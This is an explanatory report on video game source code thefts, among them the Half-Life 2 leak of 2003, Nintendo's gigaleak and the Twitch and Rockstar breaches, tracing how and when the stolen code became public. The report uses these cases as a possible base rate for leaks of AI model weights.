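# Video game source code leaks and whether the stolen code became public

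## What was stolen in these cases, and what counts as becoming public?

A video game source code leak happens when the code a company uses to make its games, which it normally keeps private, reaches outsiders without its consent. Leaks can result from an employee's carelessness or from theft. Since 2003, intruders have copied code from Valve, the developer of *Half-Life 2*; Nintendo; CD Projekt, the Polish company behind *The Witcher* and *Cyberpunk 2077*; Twitch; and Rockstar Games, the maker of *Grand Theft Auto* (GTA). Twitch is a live video streaming platform rather than a game, though much of its video shows people playing games. It belongs with the others because the thief took the same sort of material and there is no doubt about what happened to it.

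In the five cases, some of the stolen code was posted for anyone to download, some was put up for sale, and some has never appeared. The difference matters to the victim. A single thief with a copy can do a good deal of harm, but the company can at least hope to have that thief arrested or to strike a bargain. It cannot bargain with every cheat-maker and hobbyist who has downloaded a public copy.

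People concerned with AI ask the same question about a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run the model without the developer's monitoring. RAND (2024), a US research organisation, knew of one leading model, and perhaps a second, whose weights had already leaked irretrievably. It also noted that guarding particular copies has no value once a model is publicly available. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that both companies are at or below the third of RAND's five security levels, which may stop criminals but could fail against a government's hackers. One or two leaks are too few to give a base rate, meaning how often an outcome occurred in a set of comparable past cases. Game companies have lost code often enough to make a count possible,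 though their cases may not be comparable.

### What a repository holds

Source code is the human-readable instructions that programmers write to make a program. A company keeps it in a repository, which also records each change, who made it and when. This history can be as revealing as the code because it preserves abandoned features and old mistakes. A game company's repositories may also hold level-design tools, the scripts that assemble the finished game, code licensed from other firms and passwords that someone carelessly left there.

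The Twitch theft shows how varied the stolen material can be. The Record's *Twitch source code and business data leaked on 4chan* (2021) reproduced the thief's inventory: almost 6,000 internal repositories, with a history of changes going back to the site's beginnings, the Twitch apps for phones, desktops and consoles, an unreleased competitor to the online game store Steam, and the tools Twitch's security staff used to practice attacks on the company. The thief also included reports of what Twitch had paid its streamers, which are business records, not code. The thief had reason to exaggerate, but The Record downloaded parts of the 125 GB file and found contents consistent with the claims.

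Code is also kept outside the repository. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) notes that researchers' code at AI companies is on developers' hard drives and in documentation and collaboration tools. The same is true of any company whose programmers work on local copies, so an intruder may have many places to look.

Before source code can run, a program called a compiler must translate it into instructions for a processor. The resulting runnable version of the program is called a build. Players who buy a game get a build and its assets, which are the art, sound, maps and other files a game needs besides its code. They do not get the source code and cannot easily reconstruct it. Software can recover a rough version of the code from a build, but without the programmers' comments and usually without most of the names that made the code intelligible.

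These differences determine what a thief or the public can do with a stolen file. A leaked build of an unfinished game lets people play it early. Leaked source code lets them see how the game works, look for weaknesses, and change it. They can also compile their own build, but without the assets, the code of a large modern game produces a program that displays almost nothing.

Gameplay footage is further removed still, because it only records a build as it runs. In September 2022 a hacker posted about 90 clips of the unfinished GTA VI on GTAForums, a fan message board, and Rockstar confirmed that an intruder had entered its network (Silicon Republic, *Rockstar Games confirms Grand Theft Auto 6 leaks after hack*, 2022). People familiar with the game's development told Fortune (2022) that the videos were real. The leak was therefore public and authentic, but nobody could have compiled any part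 of the game from the footage. Press accounts blurred the distinction between footage and code. Bitdefender, a security company, began its article by saying that the source code of GTA V and GTA VI had appeared on the forum, but then described the post as 90 video files and some screenshots of code. A screenshot shows a few dozen lines of a program that probably runs to millions. A list of leaks based on the opening sentences of articles would include a public release of code that had not yet happened.

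### Four outcomes, and why one theft can have several

Code counts as *publicly posted* once anyone can download it without paying or being admitted to a group. It is in *restricted circulation* when more than one person holds or trades it but it is not open to all. *Sold* means a buyer has paid and received a copy. *Withheld* means the thief has kept the code, with no known sale or release.

An offer or a payment does not prove that stolen code was sold. After the Rockstar theft, the hacker invited five-figure offers for the code of GTA V. According to Press Start (2022), someone posing as the hacker then collected $100,000 in bitcoin from a would-be buyer. The impostor had no code to send, so no sale took place.

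A single theft can produce several of these outcomes because a thief usually takes more than one file, and because a seller still has the code after selling it. The seller and the buyer can each decide to pass it on later. Of the Rockstar files, the footage was public within days of the first reports, but the GTA V code took longer. Insider Gaming, a games news site, reported from leaked private messages that a group of modders (people who alter games) had bought the code and failed to resell it, after which one member posted it. TechSpot (2023) described a download link that appeared on the chat service Discord in December 2023, vanished quickly, and then circulated in group chats.

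The linked file was about 4 GB, while the full GTA V code was rumoured to be around 200 GB, and TechSpot could not establish whether the rest had also come out. "The GTA V code leaked" may therefore be true of only a fraction of the code. Whether stolen code has become public depends on which files and what date are meant, and the lag, the time between a theft and the first public posting of the stolen code, can differ from one file to the next.

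The code of GTA VI illustrates "withheld", the weakest of the four labels. Fragments reportedly surfaced in December 2023, but no full release is known. Insider Gaming's *GTA 6 Source Code Is Out in the Wild, Hacker Suggests* relayed posts on X saying that the hacker was surprised by this and thought somebody might already have the code. The posts are thin evidence. Still, outsiders can't tell whether a thief has quietly given a copy to one friend or to nobody, so the label only means that the code has been withheld as far as they know.

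The table gives the main outcome of each of the five thefts.

| Came to light | Victim | Material taken | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2003 | Valve | Source code of the unfinished *Half-Life 2* | Publicly posted before the game's release |
| 2020 | Nintendo | Source code and development files, largely for older consoles and games | Publicly posted about two years after the theft |
| February 2021 | CD Projekt | Source code of *Cyberpunk 2077*, *The Witcher 3* and the card game *Gwent* | Offered for sale, with some code posted |
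| October 2021 | Twitch (a streaming platform) | Source code from almost 6,000 repositories, and payment records | Publicly posted as a torrent |
| September 2022 | Rockstar Games | GTA VI footage, GTA V code and, by the hacker's account, GTA VI code | Footage posted first, at least some GTA V code later |

### Where stolen files appear

The Twitch thief used 4chan, an imageboard, or forum built around posting pictures. 4chan requires no registration, its users are mostly anonymous, and it had more than 22 million visitors a month in 2022. Discussions on busy imageboards can disappear within ten minutes, so 4chan is a poor place to store anything. But it gives a thief an audience, and the post only needs to stay up long enough for some of that audience to follow a link to a file hosted elsewhere.

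Telegram, a messaging service, lets an administrator broadcast to any number of subscribers through a channel that the public can read. *DarkGram* (Saha Roy, Khanmohammadi and colleagues, 2024) studied 339 such channels devoted to illicit material, with over 23.8 million subscribers between them. Stolen source code was not one of its five categories, so the study is evidence about the channels and not about game code in particular. In the channels that dealt in stolen passwords, just over half of the 35,883 posts had the file attached, free to any reader. Another 1,852 posts gave only a sample or a description and directed readers to a bot or another user to ask or pay for the rest. Finding stolen code advertised in a public channel therefore does not show that the code itself is public.

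Removing channels has limited effect. Saha Roy and colleagues reported new channels to Telegram and saw 196 come down in about three months, but operators moved to replacement channels and lost few subscribers. Their main sample came from channels with at least 10,000 followers, whose operators are presumably best able to take an audience with them.

Discord is divided into separate communities, many of which admit members by invitation. Code shared in one of these is in restricted circulation, however large the community, until someone posts an open link. Criminal forums are narrower still. A small core of experienced members tends to dominate them, and forums on the dark web require special software to reach. They are better suited to selling stolen code than to spreading it widely.

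Data extortion means demanding money from a victim in return for not releasing or selling stolen files. Gangs use extortion sites to name their victims and carry out the threat. WeLiveSecurity, a security company's news site, dates the first of these sites to late 2019, so the *Half-Life 2* thief could not have used one. It also advises caution about victim counts drawn from the sites, because the gangs choose what appears there. A company that pays promptly, for example, may never be listed.

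### Why nobody can recall a torrent

Deleting a stolen file works as long as one website holds the only copy. GTAForums removed the Rockstar clips at the company's request, but they still spread on YouTube and other streaming sites. A thief could also release a large archive of code as a torrent, which has no central copy to delete because downloaders share the file with one another.

1. The thief's software divides the archive into small pieces and computes a digital fingerprint of each one. The thief then posts a small file containing the fingerprints, or a magnet link, a line of text that identifies the archive by its contents and not by where it is.
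2. The first downloaders fetch different pieces from the thief's computer. Anyone who has a piece starts supplying it to the others, so the thief may need to send out only one full copy in all.
3. Once the downloaders hold every piece between them, the thief can disconnect. Newcomers now get the archive from strangers, and the fingerprints let them check that each piece matches the original.
4. The victim persuades the website to delete the post. This does not touch the archive, which was never on the website. Anyone who has a copy can generate the magnet link again and put it somewhere else.
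5. The victim shuts down the tracker, the server that tells downloaders where to find each other. Many torrents can do without one. Loewenstern and Norberg (2008), in *DHT Protocol*, specified a method by which the downloaders' own computers keep the list of contacts, so that "each peer becomes a tracker".
6. The victim pursues the downloaders. Torrents do not hide internet addresses, so this is possible, and copyright holders do it. But it reaches only people who are connected while someone is watching. A person who finished last week and went offline has the whole archive and is not on the list.

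If 500 people finish the download and the company gets 499 of them to delete their copies, the last one can reconnect and restart the process from the second step.

Code counts as publicly posted from the first day anyone could download it, even if every link later goes dead, because copies remain on the disks of people who have stopped sharing it. A torrent download stalls when the people still connected lack some of the pieces, and in one set of measurements 38% of new torrents had become unavailable within a month. This happens when people lose interest and stop sharing, which a victim can't bring about and which is unlikely for the code of a famous game.

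## How did the Half-Life 2 code reach the public in 2003?

Axel Gembe, the German programmer who copied the source code of *Half-Life 2*, has given several accounts of what happened. They broadly agree on how he got into Valve's network but differ on how the code got from him to other people.

Valve announced the game in May 2003 and promised to release it that September. The first *Half-Life*, a shooting game from 1998, had been a huge success, and the company had spent almost five years on the sequel. Malicious Life, a podcast on computer crime that quotes from the case papers, puts the development cost at $1 million a month. Gembe was about 20, lived with his father in a small town in the Black Forest, and had taught himself to program. He had already written malicious software, at first to steal activation keys for games he couldn't afford.

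### Inside Valve's network

Gembe wanted news of the game before other fans had it. In a 2011 interview with the journalist Simon Parkin for Eurogamer, a games site, he said he looked for servers where Valve might keep information about it and found a poorly protected one belonging to another company, Tangis. Combine OverWiki's *Half-Life 2 leak*, a history written by fans, adds that the brother of Gabe Newell, Valve's co-founder and head, managed Tangis, and that Valve had put no barrier between this server and its internal machines. From there Gembe got passwords that let him read more or less anything. He spent weeks reading design documents and, when nobody seemed to notice him, looked for the code.

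In an e-mail to Newell the following February, the hacker estimated that he had been in Valve's network for about six months. Counting back from the leak, that would mean he got in around April 2003, slightly before Valve announced the game.

Valve at first thought the intrusion was much shorter than it was. On 2 October Newell wrote on a fan forum that someone had been reading his e-mail since about 11 September, that his computer had then begun to misbehave, and that someone had copied the game's source code around 19 September. He also reported that several Valve machines had software on them that recorded what employees typed. Valve speculated that the intruder had installed it through a flaw in Outlook, Microsoft's e-mail program. Pinsent Masons' *Game code stolen and posted on line* reproduces most of the post.

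Readers soon dropped the hedge about the Outlook flaw. Willison (2003), a programmer writing the next day, called it almost certainly the cause, and TechNewsWorld was still repeating the explanation in June 2004, after the arrests. That month a post on a Microsoft blog, *Hey, they think they caught the guys*, objected that there was no evidence either way about how the hackers got in. The objection was correct, though Microsoft had an obvious interest in making it.

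Later evidence supports Gembe's version. Slashdot's *Valve Interview Helps Reveal Details Of HL2 Code Theft* (2004) pointed to a chat log in which the hacker described entering through a computer on Valve's network that Valve did not directly control. That description fits the Tangis server, and the log was circulating years before the Eurogamer interview. Newell was right about the keystroke recorders, which Gembe had tried to write himself. The date of 11 September, however, came from traffic on Newell's e-mail account and shows when somebody began reading his mail. Gembe may have been in the network for five months by then.

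### Thirteen days

Gembe said copying the code was easy. Valve's programmers kept many parallel versions of the game, and he took only the main one. He had to alter it before it would run on his computer, and even then it was missing much of its graphics and "wasn't fun". He may have copied the code more than once. Newell told the Guardian in July 2004 that the intruders had built a tool to extract the code and kept using it until October.

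*More Half Life 2 theft details emerge* (Alpha, 2004), a forum post copied from GameSpot, gives Newell's account of the release. One of the hackers put one of Newell's e-mails on a website. Valve realised that something was badly wrong and moved to shut the intruders out, and shortly afterwards the hackers released the code. They may have done so because they had lost their access and had nothing more to gain by keeping quiet, but nobody involved has said so.

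GameSpot's *Half-Life 2 source leaked* dates the first reports to late on Wednesday 1 October, and Newell confirmed the next day that the code in circulation was real. The code therefore became public about thirteen days after it was copied on 19 September.

The code spread without relying much on any one website. Ricochet (2003), in *Half-Life 2 source code stolen*, shared a news report on a car enthusiasts' forum. In that report, Thor Larholm, a researcher at the security company PivX Solutions, said people were trading copies on Internet Relay Chat, a network of live chat channels. Others used file-sharing networks and Usenet, an old discussion system that can also carry files. Anyone with a little patience could get the code, so it had become public.

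Willison put the size of the leak at 100 MB. It included the game's sound system and the physics code that makes objects fall and collide, but no graphics or levels, so nobody could play it. Silicon Republic's *Havok investigates source code heist* (2003) reported that the thieves had taken parts of a physics engine that Valve licensed from Havok, a Dublin company. *Half-Life 2 Code Stolen* (Jenkins, 2003) also listed code for another Valve game, *Team Fortress 2*, among the losses.

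On 7 October somebody released a playable version of the game. CNN/Money (2003) reported that the thieves had also taken enough maps and other components to assemble one. That morning an executive at Vivendi Universal Games, the game's planned distributor, had said the thieves had only a third of the source code. CNN/Money doubted this after the release, because making a game run from incomplete code is extremely hard.

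### Who posted the code?

Gembe says he gave the code to someone in confidence and never meant it to spread, according to the summary of the Eurogamer interview in Techgage's *The story behind the Half Life 2 source code leak*. Parkin's later book, *Death by Video Game*, contains the same claim, and Slashdot's *Hacker Who Stole Half-Life 2's Source Code Interviewed For New Book* outlines that account.

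Malicious Life attributes a different story to Gembe. Members of a group of players called myg0t eavesdropped on his online chat with a friend, learned enough to use his route into Valve's network, and took the code and the e-mails themselves. If so, nobody handed the code over to them. The two stories might both be true if the friend also had a copy, but that is guesswork.

In a third version, Newell told the Guardian that the hacker had admitted entering the server but "denied any role in the theft", and had named the people who distributed the code. Taken literally, this contradicts Gembe, who told Eurogamer that he had downloaded the code, but the Guardian may have used "theft" to mean the release. According to The Register's *Half Life hacker refused FBI sting bait* (2008), Gembe claimed credit for the breach but not for the leak in his e-mail of February 2004, a position he has held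 ever since.

Gembe's account, including his denial that he posted the code, is hard to assess. He confessed to the intrusion before the police came for him, which suggests he wasn't only trying to protect himself. But he had more reason to lie about the posting than about anything else, because Valve blamed the leak for its losses.

There is better evidence that other people were involved. In October 2003, four months before Gembe wrote to Newell, a poster in a forum thread called *Half-Life 2 Source Code Stolen :(* said that myg0t had been caught. The poster offered no proof, and Gembe spent a lot of time on fan forums, so he could have picked up the name there. Newell spoke of "hackers" and said that one of them had published his e-mail. TechSpot's *Arrests made on HL2 source code theft* (2004) reported that Valve announced arrests in several countries in June 2004.

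According to Malicious Life, Gembe admitted the hack at his trial, and the prosecution presented no evidence tying him to the posting. Kotaku Australia also notes that nobody ever proved he uploaded the code. This does not clear him, because the court had his confession to the break-in and did not need to determine who uploaded the code.

Someone other than Gembe probably posted the code. Only Gembe has said that this person was a confidant who had promised to keep quiet, and he has not publicly supported the claim with a name, a date or a message. His account also doesn't explain the playable version. He described a game that barely ran on his own machine, yet people were walking around in its levels five days after the code appeared. Either he had more files than he remembers, or whoever released the build was a capable programmer or had taken their own files from Valve.

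### The job interview

Newell also asked for help in his forum post, which was unusual. Todd Hollenshead, who ran id Software, another developer that had suffered leaks, told CNN/Money that he would have concentrated on finishing the game, since the thief might live beyond the reach of American law.

Players responded with thousands of tips. When the arrests came, Newell said that the gaming community had tracked down those involved "within a few days". That is hard to reconcile with the case papers, which show little in the way of leads for five months. In GamesRadar's *Stealing Thunder*, Valve's marketing director, Doug Lombardi, later described working with community members for a few months. These accounts could both be true if players quickly found a chat nickname but it took months to get a name and address that police could use. Years later, Newell credited players with doing more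 than the authorities to uncover "Ago", Gembe's nickname. But in the same reply, quoted in GameGrin's *Highlights From Gabe Newell's Reddit Ask Me Anything*, he acknowledged that the FBI could not tell Valve which sources had led to the arrest.

The papers that Malicious Life quotes suggest that the most useful source was Axel Gembe. In February 2004 he wrote to Newell from an anonymous address, apologised, explained how he had done it, and asked for a job. He later added that he was "no bad guy, just a little misguided". Newell replied warmly, said that Valve had hired many people from the community, and passed everything to the FBI. On 16 March the FBI's Frankfurt office wrote to the German police that the sender could be Gembe, based on details in the e-mails. The US Secret Service already had a case open against him over Agobot, a program he had written to take control of other people's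 computers.

On 26 March Gembe telephoned Valve for what he thought was a first job interview. Four employees talked to him for half an hour. Alfred Reynolds, a Valve engineer, asked whether he would rather answer technical questions or talk about the hack, and found him eager to talk about the hack. Valve then invited him to a second interview in Seattle, expenses paid, where the FBI planned to arrest him.

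The hacker never made the trip. The Register reported that he resisted the bait, but other evidence suggests he was willing to go. In his e-mails he had been pressing Newell to hurry, because he wanted to leave Germany before the army called him up. Newell said in July 2004 that Valve had persuaded the hacker to fly out, and that the authorities then changed the plan so that the German police could arrest him at home.

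Police arrested Gembe at six in the morning on 7 May 2004. *Catching up with the guy who stole Half-Life 2's source code* (2016), an excerpt from Parkin's book, opens with armed officers around Gembe's bed, telling him to keep away from the keyboard. They charged him with stealing the game, leaking it and causing more than $250 million in damage. At the station, they were at least as interested in Sasser, a computer worm that was then disrupting airlines and banks. Another young German, whom Gembe did not know, had written it.

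The police held him for one week according to HITB's *Half-Life code leak could be due to the Phatbot trojan* (2004), written at the time, or two weeks according to Malicious Life. He then had to report to them regularly until his trial in 2006, where he was sentenced to probation (two years, according to Malicious Life). By then he had a job in information security. The judge took into account his cooperation, his difficult childhood and his efforts to put his life in order.

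It is unclear which offences Gembe's sentence covered. The Register ties it to the Valve hack. Cluley's *Agobot malware case redux* attributes the leniency to prosecutors' difficulty showing how much damage Gembe's malware had done, while Combine OverWiki says the charges were unrelated to the leak. Valve had also planned civil suits, but there seems to be no record of a judgment.

### Did the leak delay the game or cost Valve sales?

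*Half-Life 2* came out in November 2004, more than a year late, and many accounts attribute the delay to the theft. The claim goes back to 7 October 2003, when Vivendi executive Christophe Ramboz told the French newspaper Les Echos that the theft would delay the launch by at least four months, to April 2004, while Valve rewrote parts of the game. *Half-Life 2 delayed until April 2004 :(* (2003) preserves the Reuters report of his statement. Valve did not confirm the new date.

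On 23 September, Valve gave up the original release date of 30 September and said it was aiming for the end-of-year holidays. The theft had happened four days earlier, but by Newell's account Valve only discovered the breach in October. He had noticed his computer behaving oddly in September and reinstalled everything on it, which suggests that Valve didn't yet know the game had been stolen. Some fans still linked the theft to the delay, and one poster in the October thread stated flatly that it was the reason.

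Vivendi's explanation would account for the delay from Christmas to April, but not for the seven months that followed. GamesIndustry.biz's *Half-Life 2 source theft details emerge* reported that, by July 2004, Valve had confirmed it was not close to finishing the game when the theft happened. The Guardian described the leaked build as "hugely incomplete", which also suggests that the game was not nearly finished.

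The leak may still have slowed Valve down. Staff were still finding infected machines two days after the code appeared, and the company reduced its internet connection to a minimum. Programmers may well have rewritten code to make the leak less useful to cheats. Nobody has said how many weeks this took, and Valve probably couldn't separate them from the weeks it would have needed anyway.

The $250 million in the charges came from a projection Valve gave the FBI. At roughly $50 a copy, that is five million lost sales, which assumes that millions of people would settle for a broken fragment of the game and never buy the finished one. David Cole, an analyst at DFC Intelligence, told the Associated Press that week that he expected no great effect, since people would pirate the finished game anyway (*Stolen Video Game Source Code Circulating*, CRN). Others were more worried, and *Game Biz Mystified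 by Code Theft* (Ratan, 2003) found people in the industry divided over how much the theft mattered.

*Half-Life 2* sold 8.6 million copies according to Parkin, and over 12 million according to Malicious Life. These sales make a loss as large as the one alleged unlikely, but they don't prove that the leak cost nothing, because nobody knows how many copies the game would have sold without it. Development costs are a better basis for an estimate. If Valve was spending $1 million a month, a four-month delay would have cost it about $4 million, plus whatever it lost by being paid later.

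Valve came close to bankruptcy while making the game because of a legal fight with its distributor, Vivendi, not because of the leak. In PC Gamer's *A summer intern once saved Valve from a near fatal lawsuit*, Newell recalled that there was no money left.

### What people did with it

The main worry in October 2003 was cheating, such as seeing through walls or aiming automatically. Willison feared that cheats would tear the new engine apart. Pinsent Masons thought other developers might study the code to learn how the game worked. Accounts of the leak contain little evidence that either happened on any scale.

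Pirates in Russia and Ukraine sold the playable version in boxes, as if it were a finished product. Impatient fans downloaded it, including a Techgage writer who doubted that something so incomplete and broken would have put anyone off buying the real game. After the game's release, the leaked build was interesting because it showed what Valve had cut, and players made videos comparing old scenes with finished ones. Combine OverWiki catalogues the differences, including an abandoned system for sharing ammunition between weapons. It now has much more to work from, since further Valve material leaked as recently as November 2026.

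Some fans rebuilt parts of the discarded version of the game as a free modification called *Missing Information*. Valve had told the FBI that the leak might cost it $250 million, but it eventually allowed the fans to make the modification.

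## Why did Nintendo's files surface two years after they were taken?

Most of Nintendo's stolen code took more than two years to become public, whereas the *Half-Life 2* code was public thirteen days after Gembe copied it. According to the account fans have pieced together, the thief, Zammis Clark, seems to have wanted the files for himself and a few fellow enthusiasts, and the public got them only after some of those enthusiasts had fallen out. Clark pleaded guilty to the break-in, but nobody has proved how the files got from him to 4chan.

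### The break-in and the sentence

Police arrested Clark, a British security researcher, in June 2017 for breaking into Microsoft, and he got bail with no restrictions on using computers. In March 2018 he entered Nintendo's internal network. According to Nintendo Life's *Security Researcher Avoids Prison After Hacking Into Nintendo's Network* (2019), he reached servers holding development code for unreleased games and obtained 2,365 usernames and passwords before Nintendo noticed in May.

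Clark pleaded guilty in London and in March 2019 was sentenced to 15 months in prison, suspended for 18 months. Neowin's *A security researcher has been sentenced for hacking into Nintendo* reports that the judge thought prison would be disproportionately harsh, given Clark's autism, face blindness and guilty plea. He was also placed under a five-year order and could face an unlimited fine and up to five years in prison if he broke it.

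Nintendo estimated its losses at between £700,000 and £1.4 million. It made that estimate a year before the main releases, so the figure can't include any harm they caused. For the same reason, the court did not have to decide whether Clark was the source of the files that later appeared on 4chan. In a statement quoted in GamesIndustry.biz's *Hacker sentenced to 18 months imprisonment for accessing Microsoft, Nintendo servers*, Nintendo said only that someone had illegally accessed its "corporate servers" and that no consumer data was involved.

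The case revealed that Clark had shared his access to Microsoft's servers with people in chat channels, and the court sentenced one of them alongside him.

### Three years of releases

Most of the dates below come from RGDWiki's *Zammis Clark Breach*, a history that fans compiled largely from 4chan threads. Its dates for the big releases match the press coverage, but its account of who gave what to whom is harder to check.

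| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 2018 | Clark enters Nintendo's network |
| April 2018 | Games and a development kit for the iQue Player, a Chinese version of the Nintendo 64, appear through a piracy group |
| May 2018 | Nintendo discovers the intrusion; two Pokémon demos from 1997 leak |
| March 2019 | Clark receives a suspended sentence |
| December 2019 | Unused artwork from *Pokémon Diamond* and *Pearl* leaks |
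| 12 and 25 April 2020 | Source code for the earliest Pokémon games |
| 2 May 2020 | Source code and design files for the Wii and the iQue Player |
| 23–24 May 2020 | Source code for the Nintendo 3DS |
| 24 July 2020 | The "gigaleak": source code and prototypes of 1990s games, and the full history of *Diamond* and *Pearl* |
| 26 July 2020 | Code for several Nintendo 64 games, including part of *Super Mario 64* |
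| September–October 2020 | More Wii material, source code for *Pokémon Sun* and *Moon*, unfinished builds of *Pokémon Sword* |
| December 2020 and July 2021 | Early Switch designs and start-up code, then more builds, documents and a manager's e-mails |

Based on these dates, the lag was 25 months for game source code and 28 months for the gigaleak. The iQue development kit, a set of programmers' tools, came out within weeks of the break-in, so counting it as source code would make the lag much shorter.

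### From Clark to 4chan

Clark started sharing files in the same month as his discovery. On 26 May 2018, according to RGDWiki, he posted a link to two playable demos of *Pokémon Gold* and *Silver* on a Discord server for people who take Pokémon games apart. Nintendo had shown the demos at a trade fair in 1997 and greatly changed the games before selling them in 1999. Clark limited the link to 20 downloads.

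The people who got the demos formed a group, Team Spaceworld, to document and translate them. According to a comment on Wikipedia's *Talk:Nintendo data leak* (2020), the discussion page for its article, they also wanted to stop anyone from posting the files elsewhere. Five days later, the demos were on 4chan and a similar site, 8chan.

These were builds, not source code, but fans learned from them that a thief had access to Nintendo's archives. Inside the group, Clark talked about what else he had, showed screenshots and sent files to several people for safekeeping. He then disappeared from the internet in late 2018.

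One of the recipients was a Pokémon fan known as Ganix. In a December 2019 statement quoted in Vice's *A Massive Leak of Nintendo Source Code Is Causing Chaos*, Ganix said Clark had acquired development tools, unfinished builds and source code, and added, "I was one of those people he entrusted things with".

Ganix released material in small amounts and sometimes disguised its origin. He anonymously gave artwork from the first Pokémon games to Helix Chamber, a group of fan researchers, who published it in February 2019. That June he gave another group a test build of *Pokémon Diamond*, with a photograph of the cartridge he said he had copied it from. Fans later concluded that he had probably compiled it from the stolen source code.

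In December Ganix uploaded the unused *Diamond* and *Pearl* artwork. A friend passed the address to 4chan, where someone exposed Ganix's identity. He then confessed on the forum of Glitch City Laboratories, a Pokémon glitch site. VGDensetsu's *Gigaleak, preservation, emulation and content distribution* relays an interview he gave a few days later and concludes that he released the artwork on his own initiative, betraying Clark's confidence.

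In his confession, quoted in Glitch City Laboratories' *Clarification on Recent Events* (2020), he also claimed, "I have nothing else in my possession". A few months later, an account with his name was posting screenshots of unseen prototypes on Discord, and a forum member asked him whether he had lied.

By then other people were releasing files in bulk. In March 2020 somebody posted on 4chan everything Team Spaceworld still had from Ganix. Ganix complained furiously that the group could not be trusted. The first source code followed within a month.

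Much of the evidence for this chain comes from people using pseudonyms, at least one of whom seems to have misled other fans about where his files came from. The dates on the files are better evidence. Every folder in the batch of 9 September 2020 is dated 13 March 2018, and the latest known file is a build of *Pokémon Sword* from 25 May 2018. Both dates fall within the period when Clark was in Nintendo's network. File dates are easy to change, but it is hard to see why anyone would have changed these.

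Clark very probably took the files, and he probably gave them to friends. Who posted the large batches in 2020 is unknown. The Wikipedia contributor attributes them to Clark's friends or "whoever his friends sent them to afterwards", which could include many people.

### An insult in the title

On Friday 24 July 2020, an anonymous user of 4chan's Pokémon board posted links to several files under the title "ppg leak time: fuck ganix". Other users suspected a virus and dared each other to click. After somebody did, fans on Discord soon began examining the source code of *The Legend of Zelda: A Link to the Past*, and one of them coined the name "gigaleak".

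The insult would have meant little to anyone who hadn't followed the Pokémon quarrels. A 4chan user called Phoebe told Vice that rival groups had been fighting since the 1997 demos leaked, because fans realised how much private collectors held and resented being left out. On this reading, the poster released the files to punish Ganix for hoarding, since a private collection loses its prestige once everyone has it.

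The poster could also have been a former associate. Ganix had denounced Team Spaceworld that spring and had gone behind Clark's back the year before. VGDensetsu connects the title with that earlier episode, though it may just have been the kind of thing people write on 4chan. Vice could not establish that Ganix ever had the July files, so the title is evidence only of the poster's mood, not of how the files got out.

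A feud among collectors would explain the delay better than anything else on record. No ransom demand or sale is known. The holders had reason to keep quiet, because rare files gave them standing among fans and Clark's case had shown that people who took such files could be prosecuted. The code circulated only within a small group for as long as the holders trusted one another. Catching Clark didn't help Nintendo much, because by then other people had copies.

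The delay helped Nintendo, because a leak in 2018 would have spoiled *Pokémon Sword*, the biggest Pokémon release in years. Clark's copies of the game all dated from more than seventeen months before it went on sale in November 2019. They appeared in October 2020, when millions of people had already played the finished game. It is not known whether anyone held them back on purpose.

### Whose server was it?

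When the Wii files appeared in May 2020, several news sites reported that they came from a hack of BroadOn, a contractor that had developed much of the Wii's software. VGC's *Nintendo has reportedly suffered a significant legacy console leak* and GameSpot's *Nintendo Wii Source Code, Internal Documents, More Allegedly Leaked* both included the claim. Digital Trends traced it to a post by Atheerios, a user of the games forum ResetEra, so the reports count as a single source.

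The inference was reasonable, since the archive was full of BroadOn's work, but a client usually has copies of what its contractor produces. The Wikipedia contributor, who also edits RGDWiki, says that nobody hacked BroadOn and that Clark found archived copies of its data at Nintendo of Europe. The contributor gives no evidence, though Retro Reversing's *BroadOn Archive* (2020) describes the May files as three large bundles of the kind people make for backups and says they came from a Nintendo server. Whoever posted the files could also have made the bundles.

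BroadOn's dates are a bigger problem for the theory. N64 Squid's *N64, Gamecube and Wii source code leak* says the company operated from 2002 to 2008. To reconcile the stories, it suggests that BroadOn ran the Nintendo servers Clark entered in 2018, which seems inconsistent with those dates. A contractor that closed in 2008 could not have held a build of *Pokémon Sword* from 2018, and it had no obvious reason to hold e-mails from a British studio of the early 1990s.

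A commenter on Smogon, a Pokémon forum, blamed a server belonging to iQue, which handled much of Nintendo's business in China. That would explain more of the material, because iQue worked on Chinese versions of Nintendo's games. When shareholders asked about the iQue rumours in June 2022, Nintendo's president, Shuntaro Furukawa, gave general assurances about information security.

A second hacker, Ryan Hernandez of California, pleaded guilty in January 2020 to crimes connected with hacking Nintendo, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *California man who hacked into Nintendo servers to steal video games*. Vice notes that the FBI found thousands of confidential Nintendo files in his possession and that nobody has said publicly what they were. He had the opportunity to leak files, but nothing else connects him to the 2020 releases.

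The files most likely came mainly from Nintendo's own network, where work by BroadOn, iQue and other partners had accumulated. Clark had more than two thousand sets of login details and could have copied from several machines, so each rival theory may be true of part of the collection.

### What was in the files

The May release was of most interest to engineers. It included descriptions of the Wii's circuits in Verilog, a language for describing hardware as code. VGDensetsu counts about 29,000 documents in the material posted around then, including presentations and internal correspondence. Retro Reversing also found another company's specifications, for a type of memory licensed from Kilopass.

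The files first appeared in a form that few people could read. Nintendo's partners had used a system called CVS, which stores each file together with its history of changes, so an ordinary text editor shows the code mixed with that history. Somebody therefore uploaded a second copy without the histories, which was easier to read but no longer showed who had changed what.

The files that surfaced in July were more familiar. HotHardware's *Massive Nintendo Gigaleak Exposes Source Code Of Classic Games And Consoles* lists source code for *Star Fox*, *F-Zero*, *Yoshi's Island* and *A Link to the Past*, along with the start-up code of two Game Boy models and development files for a cancelled Nintendo accessory. Fans also found rejected drawings of Yoshi, an unfinished game called *Super Donkey* that resembles *Yoshi's Island*, and unfinished versions of Capcom and Konami games that Nintendo had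 archived. Nintendo 64 files that surfaced two days later confirmed an old rumour that *Super Mario 64* was once meant to include Mario's brother Luigi.

Nintendo did not confirm that any of the files were real. However, Dylan Cuthbert, who had programmed *Star Fox* at the British studio Argonaut, recognised one of the tools made for the game's sequel. VGDensetsu also matched some of the files to designs that Nintendo had published in 2017 and to magazine screenshots from 1988. A hoaxer could have copied those images, as a fan once did to recreate an early version of *Sonic*, but a hoax on this scale is unlikely.

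### Two terabytes or three gigabytes?

VGC and GameSpot reported in May 2020 that more than 2 terabytes of data had leaked. The three bundles that Retro Reversing measured total about 3.5 gigabytes, less than a five-hundredth of that. The larger figure was apparently a rumour about how much Clark had taken, and reporters applied it to what had been posted. RGDWiki puts the rumoured total at over 2.5 terabytes and says not all of it has been made public.

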